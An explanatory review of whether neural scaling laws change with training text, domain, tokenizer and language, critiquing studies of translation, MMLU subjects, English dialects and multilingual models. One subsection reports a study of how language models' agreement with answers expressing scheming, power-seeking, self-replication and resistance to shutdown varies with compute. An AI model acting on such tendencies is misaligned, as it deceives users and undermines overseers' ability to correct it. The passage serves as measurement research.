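# Do Neural Scaling Laws Depend on the Training Data? Differences Between Domains and Languages

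## What a fitted scaling law says, and how data can change it

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's error to its size and the amount of training data. Researchers fit the formula to the results of small models, which take little compute to train, and use it to predict the error of a much larger model. The small models learn from a particular collection of text. If the formula differed between Python code and web pages, or between Hindi and English, a laboratory would need to train new small models each time its data changed, and a forecast based on one collection could be wrong for another.

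### Loss, parameters and computation

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over text kept out of training. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30, and at one in five the loss would be 1.61. The loss cannot reach zero, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

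Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. N usually stands for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a training run takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, this includes two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

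### The two formulas

The simpler law has one variable, the size of the model:

L(N) = E + A/N^p

E is the floor, the loss that the curve approaches as N grows without limit. The rest, A/N^p, is the reducible loss. The exponent p sets how fast the reducible loss falls, since doubling N multiplies it by 2^−p. The coefficient A scales the reducible loss by the same factor at every N. Plotted against N with logarithmic scales on both axes, the reducible loss is a straight line, with p setting its steepness and A its height. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which covers images and video as well as text, treats the floor as a fitted constant that differs between domains. It interprets this constant as an estimate of the data's entropy, the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal predictor.

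The second law adds the amount of training data:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues had already used a sum of this kind for image classifiers and small language models in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019). Most later work starts from the version that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues gave in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They interpret E as the loss of an ideal predictor, A/N^α as the extra loss of a perfectly trained network with only N parameters, and B/D^β as the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports substantially different constants from a partial reconstruction of the same data.

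With these constants, the predicted loss for 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens is 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the scale of their model Chinchilla, it is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. When one of the two reducible terms is much larger than the other, it is the bottleneck, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes that adding more of the other resource then yields almost nothing. The two laws agree when every model sees the same number of tokens, because B/D^β is then a constant and becomes part of the one-variable law's floor. Floors from one-variable fits are therefore comparable only if the models behind them had similar amounts of data.

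### How researchers fit the curve

Fitting a scaling law begins with training models of different sizes on different amounts of data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then searched numerically for the five constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. Because such a search can settle on a poor solution, they started it from many points and kept the best result.

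"Closest" is usually defined by the Huber loss. Let z be the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and the measured loss. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) gives the penalty as z²/2 when |z| is at most a threshold δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) when |z| is larger. Hoffmann and colleagues chose δ = 0.001. At that value, a run whose loss is 5% off the curve counts about 25 times less than it would under an ordinary squared error, so a few odd runs cannot pull the whole curve towards them. With a larger δ, their fit followed the small runs too closely and predicted the large ones badly.

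The last step is to extrapolate. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted their law to models with at most a sixteenth of the full parameter count and an eighth of the data, then predicted the performance of every larger configuration. The mean error was 4.5% on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and 0.5% on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. However, the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found that most scaling-law papers report no meaningful validation of their fit. The floor is especially hard to check because no model has reached it. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), the floor extrapolated from released models is about 7% below the loss of the best model measured.

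### What new data can do to the curve

Repeating the training and fitting on a second dataset may change the floor, the coefficient, the exponent, or several of these, even if the fit on the first dataset was good. The new losses may also not fit a curve of this form at all.

An invented example shows how differently these cases behave. N is in units of 100 million parameters, so A is the reducible loss of a 100-million-parameter model. Each row after the first changes one constant and keeps the other two fixed.

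| Law | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: E = 1.7, A = 0.8, p = 0.3 | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| Floor raised to 2.0 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Coefficient doubled to 1.6 | 3.30 | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| Exponent lowered to 0.2 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 2.02 | 1.90 |

In the reference row the reducible loss is 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so each tenfold increase in size halves it. Raising the floor adds 0.3 to every total loss but doesn't change the reducible loss. Doubling the coefficient raises the reducible loss to 1.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which still halves at each step. In both cases the old exponent still gives the share of the reducible loss that a bigger model will remove, and if the exponent is known, two training runs are enough to find the new floor and coefficient.

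With the lower exponent, the reducible loss falls from 0.80 to 0.50, 0.32 and then 0.20. Each tenfold increase in parameters now removes 37% of it instead of 50%, and the shortfall compounds. Reaching a reducible loss of 0.4 takes about 3 times as many parameters with the new data as with the old, and reaching 0.1 takes 32 times as many. (Doubling the coefficient also raises the number of parameters needed, but by the same factor of ten for every target.) This change is hard to see in the total losses in the last row. From 1 billion parameters upwards they are about 0.1 above the reference, which would look like a constant offset on a graph.

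To test the power-law form itself, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares each power-law fit with the best exponential curve, which flattens out much sooner. The power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller as data grew and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times smaller as models grew. Power laws are known to fit poorly at very small scales. Rosenfeld and colleagues had to add a factor to their law to cover models so small, or so short of data, that they do little better than guess. A review by Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, even allows that the power-law form may partly be an artefact of fits with too little freedom.

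### Training text, test text and tokenizer

"Changing the data" can mean three separate things, and studies that sound alike often differ in which of them they did.

Changing the training text means training new models, and any of the constants may change. Changing only the test text takes very little compute, since the same models can be scored on novels, encyclopedia articles and code. The resulting curves show how well what the models learned from one source carries over to others, but not how fast models would improve if they trained on those other sources. The fitted floor can also include a penalty for the mismatch between training and test text, on top of the entropy of the test text, because a model trained without limit on newspapers would still predict Python code worse than the best possible predictor of Python. Many studies change both texts together, by training on each dataset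 and testing on a held-out part of the same one.

Loss per token depends on how much text each token covers, which varies with the tokenizer. For English, *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from 1.01 bytes per token for single characters, through 4.57 for a common subword tokenizer, to 6.16 for a tokenizer whose tokens can span several words. If a model had a loss of 2.90 per token at 4.57 bytes per token, a model that predicted the same text equally well at 6.16 bytes per token would have a loss of 3.91. Researchers remove this effect by reporting loss in bits per byte, which would be 0.92 for both models.

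Even loss per byte depends on how the text is encoded. When Limisiewicz and colleagues inserted a dummy byte between the real bytes of English text, which adds length but no information, the best loss per byte at a fixed budget fell from 0.960 to 0.492. Comparing languages by loss per byte has the same problem when their scripts need different numbers of bytes for the same sentence.

A change of unit alone multiplies E, A and B by constants and doesn't affect the exponents. Retraining with a new tokenizer also changes how much computation the model spends on each stretch of text. In experiments by Limisiewicz and colleagues, character-level models trailed the common subword tokenizer by 0.20 bits per byte at the smallest budget and by only 0.05 at the largest, which was 200 times bigger. The gap varies too much with budget to be explained by a change of unit.

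### What the early studies concluded

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained models on growing shares of a dataset in each of four fields and found a power law in all four. The exponents for data were about 0.07 for word-level language models, 0.13 for German-to-English translation, 0.30 for speech recognition and 0.31 for naming the object in a photograph. Changing the architecture mostly moved the curve up or down. For example, two quite different architectures for word-level language models had almost exactly the same exponent, 0.066. They concluded that the exponent probably depends on the problem or on the distribution of the data, and that better architectures improve only the coefficient.

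This is decent evidence that exponents differ between tasks, but much weaker evidence that they differ between kinds of text. The error measure changed along with the task, and that alone can change the exponent. For the same image classifiers, the exponent was 0.31 when only the model's top guess counted and 0.49 when any of its top five did. The language experiments all used one corpus, the Billion Word Dataset. Even on this same text, the exponent was about 0.094 for models that predicted characters and 0.066 for models that predicted whole words.

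Kaplan and colleagues trained all their models on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and then measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a broad scrape of the web. The loss on each fell as a power law in N with a nearly identical exponent, at what they describe as a roughly constant offset from the loss on WebText2. This suggested that a new kind of text shifts the curve without changing its slope.

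The experiment changed only the test text, however, and its formula, L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a fitted constant, had no floor. Exponents from such a formula describe the total loss and are much smaller than exponents of the reducible loss. In the reference row of the table above, the total loss falls from 2.50 to 2.10 between 100 million and 1 billion parameters. Fitting a law without a floor to these values would give an exponent of 0.076, although the reducible loss has an exponent of 0.3. Raising the floor to 2.0 would change the fitted exponent to 0.067. Nearly identical exponents of the total loss are therefore compatible with different floors, and, as the last row of the table showed, a nearly constant offset is compatible with a different exponent of the reducible loss.

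Hoffmann and colleagues trained mainly on a mixture of web pages, books, news and code, but in an appendix they repeated part of the analysis on two of its components, C4 (a filtered collection of web pages) and code from GitHub. They used the same tokenizer throughout. They compared the compute-optimal split, the division of a fixed amount of computation between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss. The best number of parameters, N, grew as C^0.50 on C4 and as C^0.53 on GitHub, where C is the amount of computation. Both exponents are close to the 0.49 that the same method gave on the full mixture. They took this to suggest that their results do not depend on the dataset, as long as training does not go through the data more than once.

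That is a fair reading of the split, but it does not extend to the loss curve. Under the two-variable law, the best N grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β). Exponents of 0.3 and 0.3 give a = 0.5, and so do exponents of 0.15 and 0.15, although the second pair describes models that improve half as fast on a logarithmic scale. The floor does not affect a either. Code and web text could therefore have had quite different loss curves and still given similar values of a.

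Later work has reopened the question, with conflicting answers. Limisiewicz and colleagues, reviewing studies of programming languages and of multilingual training, conclude that scaling laws differ across domains and languages. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that the exponents are fixed and only the coefficients need explaining, though it acknowledges a rival view that the statistics of the data determine the exponent.

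## One family of models scored on many domains and translation directions

Kaplan and colleagues scored one family of models on several kinds of text and found nearly parallel scaling curves. Later studies used the same design for translation, academic subjects and regional varieties of English, and some of their curves are not parallel.

### Six translation models and eleven language pairs

Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task*, trained six translation models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In these decoder-only models, a single network reads the source sentence and then writes the translation token by token. Most translation systems at the time had an encoder to read the source and a separate decoder to write the translation. The loss covers only the tokens of the translation, so it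 measures how well a model predicts, for example, the French sentence given the English one.

The training data consisted of 471 million sentence pairs in 11 language pairs, covering eight European languages. About 454 million were general-domain text from sources such as web crawls, Wikipedia and the proceedings of the European Parliament. The other 17.5 million, under 4% of the total, came from eight kinds of financial documents, including annual reports, fund fact sheets and regulatory documents. Each model processed 210 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the collection, so many sentences appeared several times during training.

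Some language pairs had much more data than others, so Caillaut and colleagues used temperature sampling to even this out. The method raises each pair's share of the data to the power 1/t, then rescales the shares to add up to one. At t = 1 the shares stay the same, and at very large t they become almost equal. With the chosen value of t = 5, they sampled English–French only about 1.3 times as often as French–German in the general domain, although it had 3.4 times as many sentence pairs. They sampled general and financial text separately because the two differ so much in size.

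They then fitted the one-variable law, L(N) = E + A/N^p, for each domain and for each translation direction. They compared domains only on English to French and directions only on general text, so each comparison changes one factor.

Key investor information documents, standard summaries of investment funds for prospective investors, were the easiest to translate. General text was the hardest, although it dominated the training data. The models did better from English to German than from English to French, although the collection held about twice as much English–French text. Sampling had reduced that advantage, so the models trained on English–French general pairs only about 12% more often than on English–German ones. The paper plots the curves but does not tabulate E, A or p, so it gives no figure for how much of any difference is due to the exponent.

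Caillaut and colleagues suggest two reasons for the differences between domains. Key investor documents must by law follow the same structure and contain the same information, worded in a certain way, whereas general text follows no rules and is therefore the most varied. They also think rare, specialised words partly explain why the models translated regulatory documents less well. Both ideas are conjectures, since the study measured neither uniformity nor word frequency. The two factors would also affect different constants in the scaling law. Fixed wording makes a text more predictable even for an ideal model, which lowers the floor. A larger model, or one trained on more data, could learn rare terms, so these should mainly add to the reducible loss.

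### Whether the training data caused the differences

Caillaut and colleagues conclude from these curves that the scaling behaviour of translation models depends on the distribution of the training data. They argue that a law fitted to one dataset will not match another dataset, although the laws for both might share a general shape. They advise against using a law fitted on English-to-French translation to estimate performance on English-to-German.

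The advice is sound, because the two curves differ. But the experiment doesn't support the claim about training data, because every curve comes from the same six models, all trained on the same distribution, and only the test text varied. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* reports that changing the weights of the language pairs in the training distribution changed the coefficient but not the exponent.

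Each domain had its own share of the training data, and the curves probably partly reflect those shares. But general text had both the largest share and the worst results, and the shares varied together with everything else about the documents, so the design cannot separate the effect of a domain's share from the effect of its other characteristics.

The translation scores in the same paper give a rough idea of what the training data contributed. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference, and COMET is a neural network that rates translation quality. Higher is better on both. Llama 3.1 8B is a general-purpose model from Meta, and Tower 7B is specialised for translation. According to Caillaut and colleagues, only their own models were trained on the financial data.

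| Model | BLEU, general | BLEU, financial | COMET, general | COMET, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caillaut, 70M | 29.6 | 44.6 | 81.3 | 87.0 |
| Caillaut, 6.9B | 36.1 | 58.3 | 85.9 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 35.0 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Tower 7B | 33.5 | 38.9 | 85.9 | 86.5 |

Llama and Tower score about 5 BLEU points higher on financial than on general text, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model scores 22 points higher. Financial documents therefore seem somewhat easier for any model, and training on them probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. Some of the benefit from training may come from learning the documents' house style, since BLEU is higher when a translation matches the exact wording of the reference. The systems also differ in many other ways. The comparison is decent evidence that training data shifts the level of performance, but it has no bearing on the exponent.

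Whether general or financial text gained more from larger models depends on the metric. Between the smallest and the largest model, BLEU rose by 6.5 points on general text and 13.7 on financial text, but COMET rose by 4.6 on general text and 2.7 on financial text.

A mistake during testing showed how strongly results can depend on the test input alone. In training, Caillaut and colleagues had packed sentence pairs one after another with an end marker between them, so almost every source sentence followed a marker. They first tested the models without a marker before the source sentence, and the 70-million-parameter model scored 30.8 BLEU. With the marker, it scored 41.1. The 410-million-parameter model without the marker (40.9) did worse than the 160-million-parameter model with it (45.1). The language and the domain were the same in both tests. They used the marker for all their later results.

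### How far to trust the six-model curves

Each curve has three adjustable constants and is fitted to only six points, which leaves little data to check the fit. The points are also not fully comparable. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, peaked at 0.001 for the four smaller models but at 0.0001 for the two largest, because training at the higher rate became unstable. If the lower rate kept the large models from learning as much as they could in the same number of steps, the curves would flatten too early for a reason unrelated to the text. This would affect all the domains, though not necessarily by the same amount.

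When Caillaut and colleagues fitted the one-variable law to the five smaller models, it predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model poorly. They write in the text that fits to other subsets did even worse, but a figure caption lists one subset, without the 610-million-parameter model, as matching the observations. If the caption is right, leaving out one model turned a poor prediction into a good one, which would suggest that the constants are poorly determined. The two-variable law was more stable, and its curve hardly changed when they left out the largest model, but it too became inaccurate when they removed more data points. They could not say up to what size a fitted curve remains reliable.

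Using loss per token also complicates the comparison between languages. Caillaut and colleagues built one tokenizer with 100,000 tokens for all eight languages. French occurs in five of the 11 language pairs and German in two, so the text used to build the tokenizer contained nearly three times as many French sentences as German ones. This kind of tokenizer merges frequent sequences into single tokens, so a language with more text tends to get longer tokens. French could therefore have a higher loss per token than German even if the models predicted both languages equally well. This affects the domain curves less because they all measure French.

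### Text written in a language and text translated into it

Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, had already scored a much larger family of models on ten test sets and found that the exponent itself varied with the test text. The models translate between English and German and have separate encoders and decoders. The researchers trained them on about 2.2 billion sentence pairs from the web, enough that the amount of data didn't limit the results. They varied model size by adding layers to the encoder, the decoder or both.

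The total number of parameters did not determine the loss, because enlarging the decoder helped more than enlarging the encoder. They therefore gave each part its own exponent:

L(N_e, N_d) = E + A (M_e/N_e)^(p_e) (M_d/N_d)^(p_d)

Here N_e and N_d are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and the decoder, and M_e and M_d are their values in a baseline model with six encoder layers and six decoder layers. A is therefore the reducible loss of the baseline. Because the two factors multiply, doubling the decoder cuts the reducible loss by the same proportion whatever the size of the encoder.

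The formula also implies an exponent for the model as a whole. If the encoder gets a share s of all N parameters, the reducible loss is proportional to

s^(−p_e) (1 − s)^(−p_d) / N^(p_e + p_d)

The exponent is p_e + p_d for any fixed split. The encoder's share of the parameters, s, changes only the coefficient, which is smallest at s = p_e/(p_e + p_d). On every test set p_d was larger than p_e, so the decoder should get more than half of the parameters. Giving the encoder and decoder the same number of layers puts about 55% of the parameters in the decoder, and the result was barely distinguishable from the optimum.

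This law passed a harder test than the one in the six-model study. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted it to models with only one part enlarged, then predicted the losses of models with both parts enlarged, up to about 3 billion parameters. On web text, the predictions accounted for 99.8% of the variation. When they retrained some models from four different random starting points, the losses typically varied by only about 0.003.

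The test sets came from web pages, news, Wikipedia and patents, and most of these domains had two kinds of test set. In a source-original set, people wrote the sentences in English, the source language, and professional translators produced the German reference translations. In a target-original set, people wrote the sentences in German, the target language, and translators produced the English source side. The model translates English into German in both, but it has to predict a German author's own text only in the target-original sets.

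This difference mattered more than the domain. Test sets of the same kind scaled similarly whether they came from news or the web, but Ghorbani and colleagues described the exponents for source-original and target-original sets as drastically different. Making the baseline 2.5 times as large was enough to bring the reducible loss below 0.05 on all the source-original sets, but they estimated that it would have to be 11 times as large to do the same on all the target-original sets. They saw no benefit from larger models on source-original text beyond a few hundred million parameters.

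The two growth factors alone do not prove that the exponents differ. If the baseline's reducible loss had been 0.10 in both cases, exponents of 0.76 and 0.29 would give factors of 2.5 and 11. A shared exponent of 0.5 would give the same factors if the reducible losses had been 0.08 and 0.17. The evidence for different exponents is the fitted values, which the paper plots but does not list. This evidence deserves more weight than the six-model study because it comes from many more models and from measurements with little noise.

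Ghorbani and colleagues contrast their result with that of Kaplan and colleagues, who found that a new test set changed only the multiplicative constant. But Kaplan and colleagues fitted a formula with no floor, so their parallel lines do not rule out a similar effect in ordinary language modelling.

#### Why translated text behaves differently

Translationese is linguists' term for the features that distinguish translations from text written freely in the same language. Translations tend to be less diverse and less complex. When a translator works almost word for word, a model can easily predict the translation from the source. An author writing in German makes choices of wording and rhythm that an English translation may not preserve, and a model given only the English has to guess them.

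Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that a small model can already learn the simpler patterns of translated text, while larger models keep improving on natural text. They did not test this separately, for example by comparing literal and free translations of the same sentences. If this is right, a high exponent here indicates easy text, because the reducible loss vanishes quickly when there is little left to learn. The same effect could explain part of the gap between German and French in the six-model study. Caillaut and colleagues did not separate original from translated sentences, and the proportions may well differ between language pairs.

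On target-original sets, BLEU rose as loss fell, and a power law described the relation for the better models. On source-original sets, loss kept falling as models grew, but BLEU got worse beyond a certain point. BLEURT, a learned measure of quality, behaved the same way.

#### Two artificial training sets

Ghorbani and colleagues also changed the training text. They built two English-to-German training sets of about 2.2 billion examples each, using machine translation to produce one side. The first paired human-written German with English from a translation model of 380 million parameters. Larger models kept fitting this training set better, but on every test set the loss stopped improving at about 400 million parameters and then rose. No choice of constants lets a law of the form E + A/N^p describe a loss that falls and then rises. Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that the turning point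 reflects the capacity of the model that produced the English, but they did not test this.

The second set combined human-written English with German generated by a model of about 327 million parameters. Even the smallest models reached a loss of roughly 0.16, and they too showed signs of overfitting, or learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new text. Machine-generated German is apparently so regular that a small model can learn nearly all of its patterns. These experiments show that training data can affect scaling, but their texts were far more artificial than those involved in an ordinary change of domain or language.

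### Measuring whether a gap closes

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, model the gap between two test sets directly. They assume that the loss on each is a pure power law in the amount of computation C, with no floor. For a baseline test set the loss is A_1/C^(p_1), and for the test set of interest it is A_2/C^(p_2). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative scaling law:

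L_2/L_1 = (A_2/A_1) C^(p_1 − p_2)

The ratio A_2/A_1 sets the initial disparity, and the difference between the exponents p_1 and p_2 sets its trend. Suppose the second loss starts higher. If p_2 is larger than p_1, the second loss falls faster and the gap closes. If the exponents are equal, the gap stays at a constant percentage, and if p_2 is smaller, it widens. The trend is interpreted only when resampling the data suggests that its sign is unlikely to be due to chance.

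Because the relative law has no floor, however, a change in the ratio need not mean that the exponents of the reducible loss differ. Consider the invented law with a floor of 1.7, whose total loss fell from 2.50 to 1.80 between the smallest and the largest model. A second test set that differed only in its floor, at 2.0, would go from 2.80 to 2.10. Its loss would be 12% above the first set's at the start and 17% above it at the end, so the gap would appear to widen. A third test set that differed from the first only in having twice the coefficient would go from 3.30 to 1.90, and its gap would shrink from 32% to 6%. The relative law describes well which test sets benefit from scale over the measured range, but it cannot identify which constant is responsible.

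Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text. Common Pile contains public-domain and openly licensed material, including a lot of academic work. DCLM Baseline consists of filtered web pages, and Nemotron-CC combines web pages with text that a model has rephrased. The researchers tried different splits between model size and training tokens at each of seven compute budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 operations. Each scaling curve includes only the best split at each budget, so it has only seven points.

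#### Academic subjects

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. Held and colleagues measured the loss on the answers and used science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as the baseline. Other subjects had higher losses at the smallest budget but mostly caught up as the budget grew. The table shows how much higher their loss was than the STEM loss at the smallest and largest budgets.

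| Subjects | Common Pile, 10^18 | Common Pile, 10^20 | DCLM, 10^18 | DCLM, 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 29% | at most 5% | 21% | 12% |
| Social sciences | 16% | at most 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Miscellaneous, including health and business | 19% | at most 5% | 4% | 0% |

With Nemotron-CC, the loss on STEM fell from 2.45 to 1.56 and the loss on the humanities from 3.16 to 1.61, so the gap between them shrank from 29% to 3%. Under a scaling law without a floor, these values correspond to exponents of about 0.10 for STEM and 0.15 for the humanities. Leaving out the floor may do little harm here, because a model that had learned every answer could predict it almost perfectly, so the true floor could be close to zero.

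Each collection had its own models, so this part of the study also varies the training text. The collection changed the starting gaps considerably. Miscellaneous subjects began 19% behind with Common Pile but only 4% behind with DCLM. The gaps narrowed in every case, but the collection also affected how fast. The exponents for the humanities and STEM differed by about 0.05 with Nemotron-CC but, judging by the percentages in the table, by only about 0.02 with DCLM.

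#### Regional varieties of English

For dialects, Held and colleagues measured loss in bits per byte on written samples from the International Corpus of English. They used English from the United States as the baseline and compared it with samples from ten other places, including Canada, India, Nigeria, Singapore and Sri Lanka. Some varieties caught up with American English, some fell further behind, and for others the gap stayed the same.

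In all three collections, models improved faster on varieties from regions with more English-speaking internet users, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.84. The number of users, counted when researchers collected each sample, is only a rough stand-in for how much of a region's English the training data contains. Still, it is natural to expect models to improve faster on varieties they have seen more often.

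Held and colleagues also separated the effects of model size and data. When they fixed the training data at 10 billion tokens and enlarged the model, the gaps between regions shifted much as they did along the main curves. When they fixed the model and added tokens, the curves stayed almost perfectly parallel. In the two-variable law, this would fit regions that differ in the model-size term, A/N^α, but little in how the loss responds to D. However, ordinary prose has a substantial loss floor, which may differ between regional samples, so the result does not establish that α itself varies between dialects.

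#### Agreement with statements about AI risk

The third comparison measures models' agreement with risky answers instead of loss. Anthropic had published 154 sets of questions, written by language models, that test for tendencies such as a wish for power or resistance to being shut down. Held and colleagues grouped these sets into five clusters and recorded the average probability that a model gave to the risky answer. They used self-improvement, which includes the desire for more capabilities and computation, as the baseline.

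Agreement rose with computation for self-improvement, influence (such as wanting power or a large following) and self-replication, and the small gaps between these three persisted. Agreement for scheming (which includes deceiving users) and incorrigibility (which includes resisting shutdown or changes of goal) mostly stayed flat or declined, so the gap between these two and self-improvement widened.

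The changes were small. For each tenfold increase in computation, agreement with the incorrigible answers fell by 0.03 percentage points with Common Pile, 0.29 with DCLM and 0.39 with Nemotron-CC. For scheming, the change was never larger than 0.06 points in either direction. All the probabilities stayed near 50%, the value expected from a model with no preference between two answers. The models had also been trained only to predict text, and agreeing with a written statement is weak evidence of how a system would act. As with the academic subjects, the training text affected the size of the trends. The gaps were mild with Common Pile and grew much faster with the two collections made mainly from web pages.

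## Separate models for each language

Several studies have trained separate models on each human language, programming language, or language pair, and fitted a scaling law to each. They mostly report similar curves across human languages and different curves across programming languages, but the fitted constants are less clear-cut than those conclusions.

### Three languages translated into English

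Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained separate models to translate Russian, German and Chinese into English. The text came from news commentary, parliamentary proceedings, web pages and subtitles. For each language pair, they varied model size from 393,000 to 56 million parameters and trained on random subsets of the data, from about 40,000 sentence pairs up to the full collection.

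Their law combines model size and data in a different way from the sum used by Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(N,D) = [(N_c/N)^(α/β) + D_c/D]^β

N_c and D_c are fitted constants. With unlimited data, the formula reduces to (N_c/N)^α, and with unlimited model size, it reduces to (D_c/D)^β. The formula has no constant term for irreducible loss, so both exponents describe the total loss.

| Language pair | Sentence pairs | α (model size) | β (data) |
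|---|---|---|---|
| Russian to English | 51.1 million | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| German to English | 28.3 million | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Chinese to English | 35.9 million | 0.12 | 0.43 |

Gordon, Duh and Kaplan call these values remarkably similar. When the amount of data limits performance, doubling it cuts the loss by 22% for German, 23% for Russian and 26% for Chinese.

They also refitted the law using only the models trained on small subsets, with the cutoff set between 3% and 12.5% of the data. The exponents moved by between 0.003 and 0.026. The three values of α differ by no more than that, so there is no sign that the exponent for model size depends on the language. The gap between 0.35 and 0.43 is about three times the largest shift, so the data exponents probably do differ. However, the formula leaves out the loss floor, so languages with different floors could show this gap even if their exponents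 were the same.

The design also favours similar results. Gordon, Duh and Kaplan suggest that the results look alike across language pairs because the texts came from similar domains. Every model also translates into English, so much of what the models have to learn is the same for all three pairs.

Ghorbani and colleagues also varied the output language. The formula they used for English-to-German models also closely fitted a separate set of German-to-English models. This is some evidence that scaling laws take the same form across languages, but it covers only two translation directions between closely related languages.

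One apparent failure of the power law depended on the tokenizer. With less than about 5 megabytes of text, the losses levelled off at 7.8 instead of following the law. A model that used only the overall frequency of each token would have a slightly lower loss, about 7. Around half of the vocabulary's 30,000 tokens never appeared in such a small sample. When Gordon, Duh and Kaplan cut the vocabulary to 2,000 tokens, the losses followed the power law again. They also reanalysed a set of Japanese-to-English models and found that vocabulary size changed the coefficient but had little effect on α.

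### Six languages, each with its own models

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) is the largest study of this kind, with 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The text comes from MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages in more than 400 languages. In a blog post on the study, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) point out that over half of AI model users speak a language other than English, while the published scaling laws are overwhelmingly about English.

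To compare languages, Longpre and colleagues trained models of 20 sizes on one language at a time, each with a vocabulary built from that language alone. They measured a vocabulary-insensitive loss, designed to make models with different tokenizers comparable, on text held out from the same collection. They plotted the lowest loss the models could reach with each amount of computation for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. They describe the curves as nearly parallel and take this to indicate similar exponents.

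The constants in the paper's appendix do not support this. The fits use the two-variable law, with one value of α and one of β for each language. The table gives these values for models that use each language's own vocabulary and for models trained on the same text with one vocabulary shared by all languages.

| Language | Unique tokens | Floor, own vocabulary | Exponent, own vocabulary | Floor, shared vocabulary | Exponent, shared vocabulary |
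|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| French | 363 billion | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Russian | 705 billion | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 1.08 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

When each language has its own vocabulary, the exponents differ substantially, ranging from 0.26 to 0.64. A tenfold increase in both parameters and data removes 61% of the reducible loss for English (exponent 0.41) and 77% for French (0.64).

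The curves can look parallel all the same. Since C is about 6ND, it fixes the product of the two reducible terms, A/N^α and B/D^α, when α and β are equal. Their sum is then smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation:

L(C) = E + 2√(AB) / (C/6)^(α/2)

The next table applies this formula to the four languages with plenty of text. The published constants are rounded, so the losses could be off by several per cent.

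| Language | Loss at 10^18 operations | Loss at 10^20 operations | Fall in total loss | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.47 | 0.98 | 33% | 61% |
| French | 1.49 | 0.93 | 38% | 77% |
| Russian | 1.70 | 1.03 | 40% | 77% |
| Chinese | 3.44 | 1.90 | 45% | 65% |

The English and French loss curves stay within roughly 0.1 of each other between 10^18 and 10^21 operations, although the French exponent is more than 1.5 times the English one. The reducible loss falls much faster for French, but French also has a higher irreducible loss, so its total loss falls only slightly faster than that of English.

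The exponents may really differ, with the floors hiding the difference over this range, or the measurements may be too imprecise to distinguish an exponent of 0.41 from one of 0.64. The second explanation is more likely, because the exponents changed just as much when only the vocabulary changed. With the shared vocabulary, the exponent rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for English and fell from 0.64 to 0.45 for French. If 0.41 were a property of English text, a new tokenizer should not raise it above the French value. In all five languages with a floor above zero, the exponent also rose when the floor rose and fell when the floor fell, which suggests that the fit is compensating for a change in one constant by changing the other.

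"Nearly parallel" therefore fairly describes how total loss falls in these languages, at least in English, French and Russian. This similarity is not evidence that the languages share an exponent, though the table is not good evidence that their exponents differ either.

### When the text runs out

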